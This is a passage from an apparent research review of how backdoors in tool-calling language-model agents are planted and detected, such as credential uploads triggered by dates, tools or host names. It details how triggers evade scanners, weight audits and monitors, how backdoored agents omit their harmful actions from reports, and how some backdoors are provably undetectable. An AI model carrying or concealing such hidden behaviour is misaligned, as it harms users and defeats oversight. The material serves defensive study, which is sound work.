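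This negative result concerns removal and doesn't show that probes fail at detection. A probe can detect a behavior accurately even if removing the signal it reads doesn't stop that behavior. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a similar pattern in language models playing a European scholar from the year 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the readings of probes meant to detect whether the model treats a statement as true shifted accordingly. But removing the probes' directions from the activations reduced the effect by at most 13%, so the signal they had picked up accompanied the answers but did little to cause them.

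In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. A direction that reliably indicates a backdoor at its normal strength could therefore have a quite different effect when a defender doubles or reverses it.

Steering could be more useful for bringing out a payload than for suppressing one, because the defender might not need to supply the trigger. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack trained steering vectors without specifying what behaviour they should produce, and detected backdoors in a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. The backdoors concerned a simple arithmetic task. Other vectors trained the same way got a chat model to give detailed instructions for building weapons of mass destruction, a behaviour nobody had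 planted. If steering makes an agent upload credentials, the defender still has to work out whether an attacker planted that behaviour or the steering created it.

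## What changes when the hidden behaviour is a tool call?

Researchers built most of the detectors described so far for models that return a label or text. An agent reads far more text than its user writes, so a trigger can reach it in more ways. The action the trigger causes also has to be something software will execute, so it has to take the same form as the agent's harmless actions.

### Where the trigger can be

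Two papers from 2024 introduced the usual way of classifying agent backdoors. In one of them, *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in what the environment returns, such as search results. They tested both on a shopping agent. With the trigger in the request, asking for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas. With the trigger in the search results, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas whenever a pair appeared. With 50 poisoned examples, the first attack worked on every test request and the second on 78%.

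*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides attacks by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into someone else's agent. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger where the agent will find it, for example as an invisible button on a web page. The paper's backdoors worked 85% to 100% of the time. A company that lets only its own staff use an agent mostly prevents active attacks, but passive attacks can still reach the agent.

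Zeng and colleagues list four places where a trigger can be, and each requires a different kind of test.

| Where the trigger is | Example | What a tester has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A date or a company name | The agent's settings |
| User's request | The name of a code repository | The requests |
| Tool result | A host name printed by a command | The files, pages and machines the agent encounters |
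| The agent's own earlier steps | A phrase the agent wrote while working | The kind and length of task |

The list of available tools can also be part of the trigger. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in two small coding models and ran them in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. One backdoor needed both a trigger phrase and CronList, a tool specific to Claude Code. With both present, it worked 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never worked, even with the phrase present. Testers who remove some of an agent's tools to simplify an experiment could therefore disable the backdoor they are looking for.

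The larger model also issued the payload in 5% of runs that had CronList but no trigger phrase, so about 60 ordinary runs would probably have exposed the backdoor. Most of the other backdoors in the study never activated without their triggers.

Some triggers come in several pieces. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that responds to short strings scattered across a conversation, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites one with pieces in different parts of the prompt. The second paper also describes a shift from rare tokens, which look odd in context, to triggers that depend on meaning. Syros and colleagues mention a backdoor that responds to input length, so there is no suspicious phrase to find.

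*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they enter an agent's planning, memory or tools. An agent may save text to memory during one task and retrieve it in another, so a test that starts with an empty memory can miss a trigger that a long-running agent would encounter.

### What sets the payload apart

A backdoor can work well in one harness and less well in another because its payload has to match the harness's format. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoors on sessions from Claude Code, where they worked 97% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. In Pi, which has a similar tool for running commands, the rates were 74% and 77%. In Codex, which requires a different form of call, they were 37% and 63%. A test that finds no backdoor in one harness is therefore weak evidence about another, and an agent is best tested in the harness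 that will run it.

Zeng and colleagues found that a payload can also carry over to a format missing from its training data. They trained one edit on 15 formats, and in recorded sessions using a sixteenth format, the edited model predicted the complete harmful call 40% of the time.

Syros and colleagues divide payloads into two kinds. Some end the task, for example by deleting the files the agent was working on. Others run alongside the legitimate work, like the upload in *SilentCall*. A user would notice the first kind quickly, though too late, but may not notice the second, because it can leave every visible result correct.

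A payload can even be a call to a tool the agent is supposed to use. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to send translation tasks to one particular service out of three. The translations could still be correct, but whoever ran that service could read everything the agent sent. The shopping agent also looked normal by its completion rate. The version that reacted to search results completed 89% of its sneaker tasks, compared with 86% for a clean agent with the same amount of training. But its purchases matched the requests less well, scoring 40 compared with 55.

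The payload can also come long after the trigger. Yang and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks it to delete one file, in a request that contains the trigger. The agent lists the folder's contents and moves into the folder as usual, then deletes everything there. Most of the evidence is about shorter delays, however. In Syros and colleagues' experiments, the harmful call came in the step right after the trigger.

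The recovered payload may be only a short command that downloads a longer script. The defender then learns the attacker's address but not necessarily what the script would do, and the attacker can replace the script after the scan.

### Which assumptions still hold

Trigger inversion for classifiers relies on a short list of possible outputs. An agent's tools form such a list (Claude Code has about 40), but the list usually includes a tool that runs any command the agent writes, and knowing that the payload uses that tool barely narrows the search.

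A defender can still make a short list of harmful actions, such as sending out credentials or deleting files. But knowing the action may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed the defender already knew the action. They trained steering vectors that made a model perform the action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger meant. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

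The second assumption is that one trigger works on many inputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) offers some support from tests on harmful answers to prompts, where a trigger's position made little difference and alternative words could also activate the backdoors. If the same held for agents, a search could succeed with an approximate trigger in roughly the right place. But the CronList backdoor is a clear counterexample for agents, because a search could insert the correct phrase into thousands of sessions without that tool and never see the hidden behaviour.

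The assumption of a fixed payload holds up fairly well. An upload has to go to an address the attacker controls, and changing one character could send it somewhere else. When Syros and colleagues' backdoors activated, they nearly always produced exactly the intended command. The text around the command varies, though. *SilentCall*'s upload follows whatever legitimate command the task requires, so the full output differs each time even if the harmful part is always the same.

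Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised training data, which may be scarce. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 pieces of text from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

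Triggers may also be harder to recover from agents, because developers usually train an agent only on the text it writes and use the user's messages and tool results only as context. If the trigger was always in a tool result, the model learned to react to it but had no direct training in writing it, so leaked text might contain the payload without the trigger. This is an inference from how the training works, and Microsoft's experiments did not cover it. A leaked payload would still be a good reason to reject the model.

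Detection methods that look for changes in the weights depend least on the payload. A detector can compare a suspect model with its base whether the backdoor writes an insult or a tool call. How the attacker planted the backdoor matters more. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoor alongside about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks, which could help hide it. In Zeng and colleagues' edits, each altered neuron promotes one token of the payload. A defender who found those neurons might uncover the harmful command by comparing what they add to the output with the model's representation of each token.

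### Following likely continuations into a tool call

The following analysis applies the BAIT scanner's search for predictable payloads to a tool call and shows in more detail what goes wrong. The probabilities are invented.

Suppose the harness expects a structured record that begins with a bracket, followed by 12 fixed tokens that name the tool and introduce the command. Each of those tokens has a probability of about 99%, because every call to this tool contains them. Suppose also that a clean agent starts 60% of its tasks by listing the files in the folder and the other 40% by opening the readme file. If the listing command has three tokens, with probabilities of 60%, 95% and 95%, the average over all 15 tokens is

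(12 × 0.99 + 0.60 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 15 ≈ 0.96

This is above BAIT's threshold of 0.9, so BAIT would flag a clean agent for listing files. Yan and colleagues found the same kind of error when they ran BAIT on code-writing models.

The search could also miss a real payload. Without the trigger, a backdoored agent would still usually start by listing files, and the attacker's command might have a probability of only 1%. BAIT normally avoids this problem by trying every possible first token. But here the first token is always the bracket, and the token that distinguishes the attacker's command from the file listing comes 13 tokens later.

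BAIT did flag the one BadAgent model that Shen and colleagues tested, but this may have been an easier case. In an example of training data from Wang, Xue and colleagues, the agent writes that it has detected the trigger before issuing the harmful command. That announcement gives a scanner distinctive text to follow.

Because the defender knows the format of a tool call, a scanner could write the fixed part itself, try every token as the start of the command, and leave the fixed tokens out of the score. This would prevent false alarms caused by the format, but not those caused by common commands.

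The attacker's command may also begin like an ordinary one. Suppose the training data contain 100 commands that download from the attacker's address and 900 that download from other places. A model that ignored the rest of the prompt would give the attacker's address a probability of about 10% after the name of the download program, and the search would probably drop it. Few ordinary commands contain the first distinctive part of the address, so the rest should be very predictable once that part is in place.

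The defender could therefore prepare a list of risky openings, such as the start of a download, an upload or a deletion, and search for what follows each one. BAIT's published times suggest that each search would take about 20 minutes for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 20 openings would take a little under seven hours. Real agent sessions would take longer to scan because they are much longer than BAIT's prompts. The scanner would also have to try each opening after a complete legitimate command, or it would miss a payload like *SilentCall*'s.

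The scanner could judge the results by looking for arguments that stay the same when the task changes. A clean agent's file names and addresses should mostly depend on the project. If an upload goes to the same unfamiliar address in 20 unrelated projects, the task is unlikely to explain it. Some harmless values would also recur, such as the address of a public software library, so the defender would need a list of exceptions or a clean model for comparison.

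CodeScan replaces names and values with placeholders, which could erase this evidence, because an upload to the company's own storage and one to an attacker may differ only in the address. A scanner for tool calls would need to ignore differences in structure but keep the values.

No published experiment appears to have tested this kind of search on tool-calling agents, so its error rates on them are unknown. The search also requires the tester to start a tool call and have the model continue it, which a hosted service may not allow.

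### Token probabilities while an agent runs

Other detectors measure a model's confidence as it writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the term "sequence lock" for the unusually high and steady confidence with which a backdoored model produces its payload. This signal is weaker for tool calls because an agent also writes the fixed parts of a harmless call with high confidence, which makes BAIT less reliable too.

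Feng and colleagues tested a similar signal in BackdoorAgent. Their framework runs agents on four kinds of tasks (answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving) and records the plan, retrieved memories and tool results at each step. They applied CleanGen, a method that compares a suspect model's probabilities with those of a reference model, to runs with and without a trigger. Tokens belonging to the attacker's goal had higher probabilities on average than other tokens, but the difference was small and inconsistent across the tasks. The method did only modestly better than guessing.

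Feng and colleagues attribute this to delay and dilution, since the harmful effect may come several steps after the trigger, with ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results in between. Yang and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with an older text detector, which worked poorly partly because the defender didn't know which step to examine.

The result is weaker evidence about backdoors in a model's weights than it may seem, because most of the seven attacks in BackdoorAgent put text into the agent's plan, memory or tool results, which is closer to prompt injection. There is no particular reason to expect an unmodified model following planted instructions to be as confident as a model trained on one payload. BadAgent, which originally relied on fine-tuning, succeeded in only 7% to 27% of cases here. The average across all the attacks could also hide a stronger signal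 from some of them.

BackdoorAgent gives clearer evidence that task scores are a poor way to detect such attacks. In one test, a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B did what the attacker wanted in 88% of triggered runs. It still solved 76% of its tasks, compared with 78% without the attack.

### What helps the defender

In some ways, tool calls are easier to examine than ordinary prose. Software can separate the tool's name from its arguments, compare calls from different runs, and check whether the user's request explains them. An isolated test environment, or sandbox, can record every file the agent changes and every connection it tries to open. The defender can then judge an upload by where the data went, regardless of how the agent worded the command.

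The sandbox should record attempts as well as successes. In one of Syros and colleagues' weaker backdoors, the agent issued a harmful call in 41% of triggered runs, but the attack succeeded in only 33% because some of the commands contained mistakes. A defender who looked only for stolen data would have missed the failed attempts. Placing fake credentials in the sandbox would make this kind of theft easier to recognise, because no legitimate task should send them anywhere.

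The agent's written reasoning may provide another clue. Syros and colleagues' agents mentioned the trigger in their reasoning before issuing the payload, and a monitor could search for such remarks. This won't catch every backdoor, since the researchers also cite models that carry out the attacker's instructions while their reasoning looks harmless.

A sandbox still has to present the trigger. If the trigger is the host name of a production database, an agent that never connects to that database will behave normally. To try many possible triggers quickly, the defender could save ordinary sessions, change one piece of text in a tool result, and ask the model only for its next action. At five seconds per attempt, the three million tests needed for a one-in-a-million trigger would take about 174 days on one machine, while full five-minute runs would take more than 28 years. This method would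 miss payloads that come several steps later, so the defender would still need some complete runs.

Companies also know many of the names an attacker might use to single them out, including their host names, repositories and user accounts. Trying each of 500 such names in 100 saved sessions would take about three days. Anthropic, for instance, would probably catch Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger this way.

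## How well have detectors done on backdoored agents?

In September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues tested detectors on their own *SilentCall* agents, which upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. In November, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested detectors on models they had backdoored by editing a few neurons. Both teams had some success, but most of their detectors relied on the team's knowledge of what it had planted.

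### Making the hidden command slip out

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first token of a hidden command has a probability of 0.01% and one ordinary token has the other 99.99%. At a temperature of 1, the command starts about once in 10,000 attempts. At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square roots of the two probabilities, which are 0.01 and almost exactly 1, so the command starts about once in 100 attempts. The rest of the command may then follow easily, because the model learned it as a fixed sequence.

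Pallakonda and colleagues tested six backdoored agents this way, three with 4 billion parameters and three with 8 billion. For each size, they also trained a benign twin on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. All the requests had dates before 2026, so any upload was a leak. The table gives the share of requests in which the upload appeared.

| Temperature | Six backdoored agents | Two benign twins |
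|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 0% to 0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% to 2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1% to 4.1% | 0% |

The twins never issued the upload command in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures. The team flags a model if the command appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at a temperature of 2.0, and all six backdoored agents were well over that threshold. The agent that issued the command least often did so 62 times. At that rate, a defender who knew nothing about the date would have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once in about 150 requests.

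However, the researchers counted uploads by searching for the attacker's address, which they already knew. No clean model would write that exact address by accident, so the twins' perfect record was almost guaranteed. A real defender would need a general way to recognise suspicious commands. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using part of a monitor they built for tool calls, but they haven't tested the idea on other payloads.

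At the full monitor's false positive rate of 1.73%, false alarms alone would make a clean agent fail the 0.5% rule. If each trial produced one call, 3,000 trials would give about 50 flagged calls from a clean agent and 110 from the least leaky backdoored one. A defender could notice that difference, but only after estimating how many false alarms a clean agent would produce. That number would probably be higher at a temperature of 2.0, because agents also make more mistakes there. One of the larger agents issued the call the user wanted on 90% of requests at a temperature of 0 and on 69% at 2.0.

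Checking for an unfamiliar address that recurs across unrelated requests might work better.

How much an agent leaks also depends on how the attacker trained it. Some of the six agents had gone through reinforcement learning that penalised stray uploads. At a temperature of 2.0, this cut the leak rate from 3.0% to as little as 2.1% in the smaller agent and from 4.1% to 3.8% in the larger one, which doesn't help the attacker much. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller agent with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The backdoor worked reliably in 63 of them. In 27 of those, the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, and 20 of the 27 issued the upload on more than 2% of ordinary requests even at a temperature of 0, compared with five of the other 36. Ordinary testing could therefore expose an attacker who uses more poisoned than clean data.

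Other backdoors may leak far less. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model was related to its backdoor. The researchers ranked the texts by how differently the suspect model and a clean copy processed them. The related text came second, behind a bare number and ahead of an arithmetic statement, so a defender would still have had to work out which of the three mattered.

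### Comparing a suspect with a benign twin

Pallakonda and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning had changed each agent's weights. For each weight matrix, they compared the distributions of the original and fine-tuned weights using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the widest gap, at any value, between the share of original weights below that value and the share of fine-tuned weights below it. For example, if 50.0% of the original weights and 50.6% of the fine-tuned ones are below zero, and no other value gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.006.

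The researchers took the largest statistic across the matrices they measured. It was 0.0067 for the smaller backdoored agent and 0.0030 for its twin, a ratio of 2.20. For the larger pair, it was 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. An agent's value is hard to interpret without its twin's, because the larger twin, which had no backdoor, had drifted about four times as far from its base model as the smaller backdoored agent.

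Part of the gap came from longer training. The backdoored agents had about twice as much data, so they trained for 398 steps while the twins trained for 200. When the researchers compared them after the same number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the smaller agent and 1.25 for the larger one. Their suggested cut-off is 1.3, so the larger agent would have passed as clean. For such cases, they also compare the models' internal activity on 500 ordinary prompts, with a cut-off of 1.15. The larger agent's ratio was 1.20, which is above that cut-off, but the smaller agent's was 1.04.

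These cut-offs rest on a single benign twin for each size. Nobody knows how much two benign twins would differ if only the random training seed changed. A model that had learned a harmless extra habit might also drift further than its twin, and the experiment included no such model.

To train a twin, the defender has to know the training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate. The twins in this experiment were also trained on the attacker's own clean conversations. A model hub would have to find or generate its own, and Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how closely these have to match the attacker's. Computing power is less of an obstacle, since training a backdoored agent took about half an hour on four graphics processors and a twin takes fewer steps.

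This audit would almost certainly miss the kind of edit that Zeng and colleagues made. Changing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 alters less than 0.06% of a weight matrix, so the statistic can't rise above 0.0006, a fifth of the drift in the smaller benign twin. Comparing the model directly with the original would still reveal the edit.

### Benchmarks and training loss

Benchmarks for honesty and safety might expose a backdoored agent if the poisoned data made it less honest or less safe in general. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four and found no consistent difference between the backdoored agents and their twins. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger backdoored agent scored 55.6 and its twin 55.3. Both scored below the base model's 67.0, so ordinary fine-tuning explains the drop. On XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals, the backdoored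 agents did slightly better than their twins.

The largest gap was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the larger backdoored agent scored 7.7 points below its twin, while the smaller one scored only 1.6 points below. Because there was only one twin for each size, the researchers couldn't tell whether the 7.7-point gap was due to chance.

In this experiment, a company fine-tuning a model on someone else's data could not have detected a backdoor from the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. Four runs with the same mix of poisoned and clean data ended with nearly identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

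These results all come from two sizes of Qwen3 model, with one trigger and one payload. A weaker backdoor or a more varied payload could easily give different leak rates and drift.

### Asking frontier models to inspect the weights

Zeng and colleagues collected 217 models, of which 103 were unedited public models and 114 contained one of their edits. They had two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit each one in a fresh session with a two-hour limit. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no original for comparison and no information about the attack, trigger or payload. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

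| Auditor | Models audited | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (1.9%) | 96 | 5 |

I find it hard to rank the two.

Astra caught more of the edited models than Opus 5.5 did, but it never called any model clean, so a buyer who installs only cleared models would have none. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 unedited models, but also 47 edited ones. A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 therefore cuts the odds that a model contains such an edit by only a little more than half.

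Astra's "undetermined" verdicts are understandable, because finding nothing odd in billions of weights doesn't rule out a backdoor. But if Astra gives that verdict for nearly every clean model, the verdict provides little information about the edited models that also receive it.

The percentages are also less reliable than one might expect from 114 edited models. All of them are variants of three base models, and each auditor examined each model only once, so a second audit could have ended differently.

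In an earlier trial, Zeng and colleagues gave an edited model to one session of Claude Opus 5 and its unedited counterpart to another. The session with the edited model found all seven altered neurons and recovered the payload, a harmless marker. This result is less impressive because the instructions included an example that named one of the edited neurons. The session with the unedited model reported tampering where there was only an attention sink, a common pattern in which a model directs spare attention to a few tokens.

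Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) summarises the research as showing that frontier agents can identify anomalous weight edits. This is often true, at least for this kind of edit. No similar test seems to exist for agents backdoored by poisoned fine-tuning, which spreads changes over far more weights.

### Five measurements of a neuron

Zeng and colleagues also built a cheaper detector, a classifier that uses five measurements of the model's last feed-forward layer. Each neuron in that layer has three lists of weights, called gate (g), up (u) and down (d). If h is the list of activations that reaches the layer, the neuron's activity is

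activity = s(g · h) × (u · h)

The function s returns almost zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, so the gate works like a switch. The neuron then adds its down weights, multiplied by its activity, to the model's activations. A neuron that forces a payload token has to stay off during ordinary text, switch on at the right moment and push the model's output strongly towards that token. The five measurements are meant to detect signs of this in the weights.

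| Measurement | What it looks for | ROC-AUC on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Write magnitude | Unusually large down weights | 0.86 |
| Gate and up alignment | Gate and up weights that point in the same direction | 0.89 |
| Token alignment | Down weights that point towards one particular token | 0.94 |
| Three-projection sum | An unusually large or small product of the three lists' sizes | 0.76 |
| Rank agreement | A neuron near the top or bottom of all three size rankings | 0.78 |

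The first three measurements use only the neuron with the largest down weights. The other two score every neuron in the layer and keep the highest score. For rank agreement, a neuron's score is the sum of ln(N/r) over three rankings, where N is the number of neurons and r is the neuron's position counted from the nearer end of the ranking. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, a neuron scores 28.2 if it comes first in all three rankings, 10.8 if it comes first in one and in the middle of the others, and 2.1 if it is in the middle of all three.

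The researchers trained the classifier on 151 models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only the first three measurements, it flagged 28 edited models and three clean ones.

### Why it may miss other backdoors

The measurements fit this attack closely because the researchers knew how it worked. The first three measurements follow from the attack's mathematics. For example, in the simplest version of the edit, the gate and up weights point in exactly the same direction. The other two came from a language model that had seen the attack's code.

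The test models also closely resembled the training models. For each combination of base model and trigger type, the researchers made 19 edited versions, 18 of which differed only in their training settings. They then split the versions at random, which put versions of the same edit in both the training and test sets. The 91.4% therefore measures how well the classifier recognises new versions of edits it was trained on. It might do worse on a fourth base model, or on an edit that changes more neurons. The researchers made one such edit, which changed 60 neurons to cover 15 agent formats, but it wasn't among the 114 versions.

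A proof by Zeng and colleagues helps explain when detection should work. If one neuron handles each payload token, and the neurons' effects are strong and distinct enough, the product of the three lists' sizes exceeds a certain minimum for every edited neuron. When more neurons handle each token, the guaranteed minimum for the largest product gets smaller. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the actual products or detection rates would fall. The result applies to a simple cut-off on the product, not to the classifier they tested.

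There is no such guarantee for a poisoned fine-tune. The *SilentCall* training changed weights throughout the model, and Pallakonda and colleagues found the clearest drift in the early layers. The five measurements cover only the last feed-forward layer, so they might not show anything unusual.

High-temperature sampling probably has the opposite weakness and works less well on edited models. Their edited neurons stay almost inactive without the trigger, so a higher temperature has little to amplify. When Zeng and colleagues let two edited models respond freely to requests without the trigger, one produced the payload in about three of 2,169 runs and the other in none of 2,104. Nobody seems to have repeated this at a temperature of 2.0. Until someone tests each detector on the other team's models, a defender would be wise to use both.

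### How often a flag would be right

How likely a flagged model is to be backdoored depends partly on the base rate, r, which is the share of all models that are backdoored. If t is the share of backdoored models the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, then

chance that a flagged model is backdoored = r·t / [r·t + (1 − r)·f]

If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a model flagged by Zeng and colleagues' classifier has about a 0.9% chance of being backdoored. The classifier flags 91.4% of backdoored models and 9.7% of clean ones, so the chance is 0.000914 / (0.000914 + 0.0969).

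This figure is rough because the false positive rate comes from three mistakes on 31 models. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 26%. A flag would be right about 4% of the time if the rate were 2%, and about 0.4% of the time if it were 26%, so a flag would probably be wrong anywhere in that range.

For half the flagged models to actually be backdoored at this base rate, the detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, its designers would need to test it on roughly 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

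The frontier auditors do somewhat better because they flag so few clean models. At the same base rate, about 7% of Astra's "tampered" verdicts would be correct, compared with 3% of Opus 5.5's. But Astra wrongly flagged only one of 103 models, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.02% to 5%, so the share of its "tampered" verdicts that are correct could be anywhere from 1% to 75%.

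Combining the detectors could help a lot. If the classifier screened every model and Astra audited only the flagged ones, a model flagged by both would have about a 40% chance of being backdoored, assuming the two make independent mistakes. The pair would catch about two thirds of backdoored models. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because a clean model with a strange-looking neuron could mislead both.

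The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption and may be much too high. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen the technique in use. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious repositories among nearly 3.3 million, or about one in 650,000, but it checked templates and hidden files, not weights. At that rate, only about one in 70,000 of the classifier's flags would be correct.

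The base rate is higher among models that a defender already has reason to suspect, such as an unknown publisher's model that has unexplained changes. If one in ten of those models is backdoored, about half the classifier's flags would be right. Even at the original base rate, the classifier could serve as a first screen, leaving about 98 of every 1,000 models to examine more closely.

The same calculation isn't possible for high-temperature sampling. Its 12,000 clean trials came from only two clean models, so they don't show how many clean models a more general version of the test would flag.

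### From a leaked command to the trigger

None of these detectors recovers a trigger. High-temperature sampling can reveal the payload, while the weight audit and the classifier only produce suspicion scores. A leaked command would make the trigger easier to find, because the defender could measure how the model's probability of writing that command changes with the date, the host name or the user's account. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

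The backdoored agents' failure to mention the upload might also help identify them. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the upload and its result into the base model's history, the model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored agents never mentioned it at a temperature of 0. A defender could insert an upload that nobody asked for and check whether the agent reports it. This check would need testing, because the benign twins might also fail to mention the upload, and the backdoored agents might still mention other commands.

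There is very little evidence from other detectors. BAIT's single success was on a BadAgent model, and heavy poisoning may have contributed to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that BadAgent's main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. Apart from those by Pallakonda and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, no study published up to early December 2026 appears to have measured a pre-deployment detector's error rates on a collection of backdoored tool-calling agents. Nobody seems to have run Microsoft's trigger scanner or CodeScan on tool-call payloads at all.

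Huang and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence from an agent's internal activations. Their agent transferred money when the user's internet address belonged to a certain block. They examined it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the output tokens that each layer's activations promote. When the address was outside the block, the agent behaved normally, but tokens related to the trigger remained prominent until the final layer. A defender might therefore see signs of a backdoor by testing inputs similar to the trigger, even without finding the trigger itself.

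One reason for caution is that the researchers calibrated the lens on data that included poisoned examples, which a defender wouldn't have. The lens may also have been picking up the stock phrase the agent used to announce its trigger. Traces of the trigger remained even after the researchers had trained the harmful behaviour away, so finding one wouldn't show that the backdoor still works.

Pallakonda and colleagues' runtime monitor can still block a harmful call after deployment if all of these tests miss the backdoor. It caught every instance of the one payload they tried.

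## Does theory rule out finding some triggers?

When one detector misses a backdoor, a better one might still find it. But cryptographers have shown that, for some simple kinds of model, an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical detector would ever find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be. What this means for agents depends on the details of the proofs.

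### Hidden from anyone who can only ask questions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell applicants instructions for changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves their loans.

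In their definition, an honest training procedure takes data and returns a classifier. A backdoored procedure returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. If a backdoor is undetectable, every efficient detector has a ROC-AUC very close to 0.5.

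The definition has a weaker form for black-box detectors, which can only submit inputs and read the labels, and a stronger form for white-box detectors, which can also inspect the weights.

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signature is a mark on a message that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. If an input contains a valid signature, the check overrides the label. Otherwise, the classifier works exactly as before. To find a trigger, a tester would have to forge a signature. If one input in 2¹²⁸ contained a valid signature, the tester would need about 10³⁹ random tests under the sampling bound of 3/p.

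The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It covers any classifier, and part of it holds even if the defender has the weights. That defender might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide. But the defender still couldn't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, so trigger inversion would fail however it used the gradient. The defender could know that the model is backdoored, and perhaps what the backdoor does, without recovering a trigger.

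Records of past attacks wouldn't help much either. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't produce a new one, a property the researchers call non-replicability. They also show that any network can be rewritten as a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves completely unchanged, so further training wouldn't remove the backdoor. (A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that nothing happened.)

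### Hidden with the weights in view

For the white-box result, the researchers turned to a much simpler kind of model. It has a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Training adjusts only the output weights, w:

label = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, and gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers for hidden unit i. The attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look random but share a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the sign of every cosine by changing an input slightly, which reverses the label.

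To tell the tampered numbers from truly random ones, a detector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). If no efficient method exists for the lattice problem, then no efficient test of the weights can detect the tampering, even if the defender also has the training data. This includes tests based on singular values and trained meta-classifiers. A similar result for networks with a more common kind of hidden unit, the ReLU, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

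This backdoor is less robust than the signature-based one. Its trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract the original to get the trigger and reuse it.

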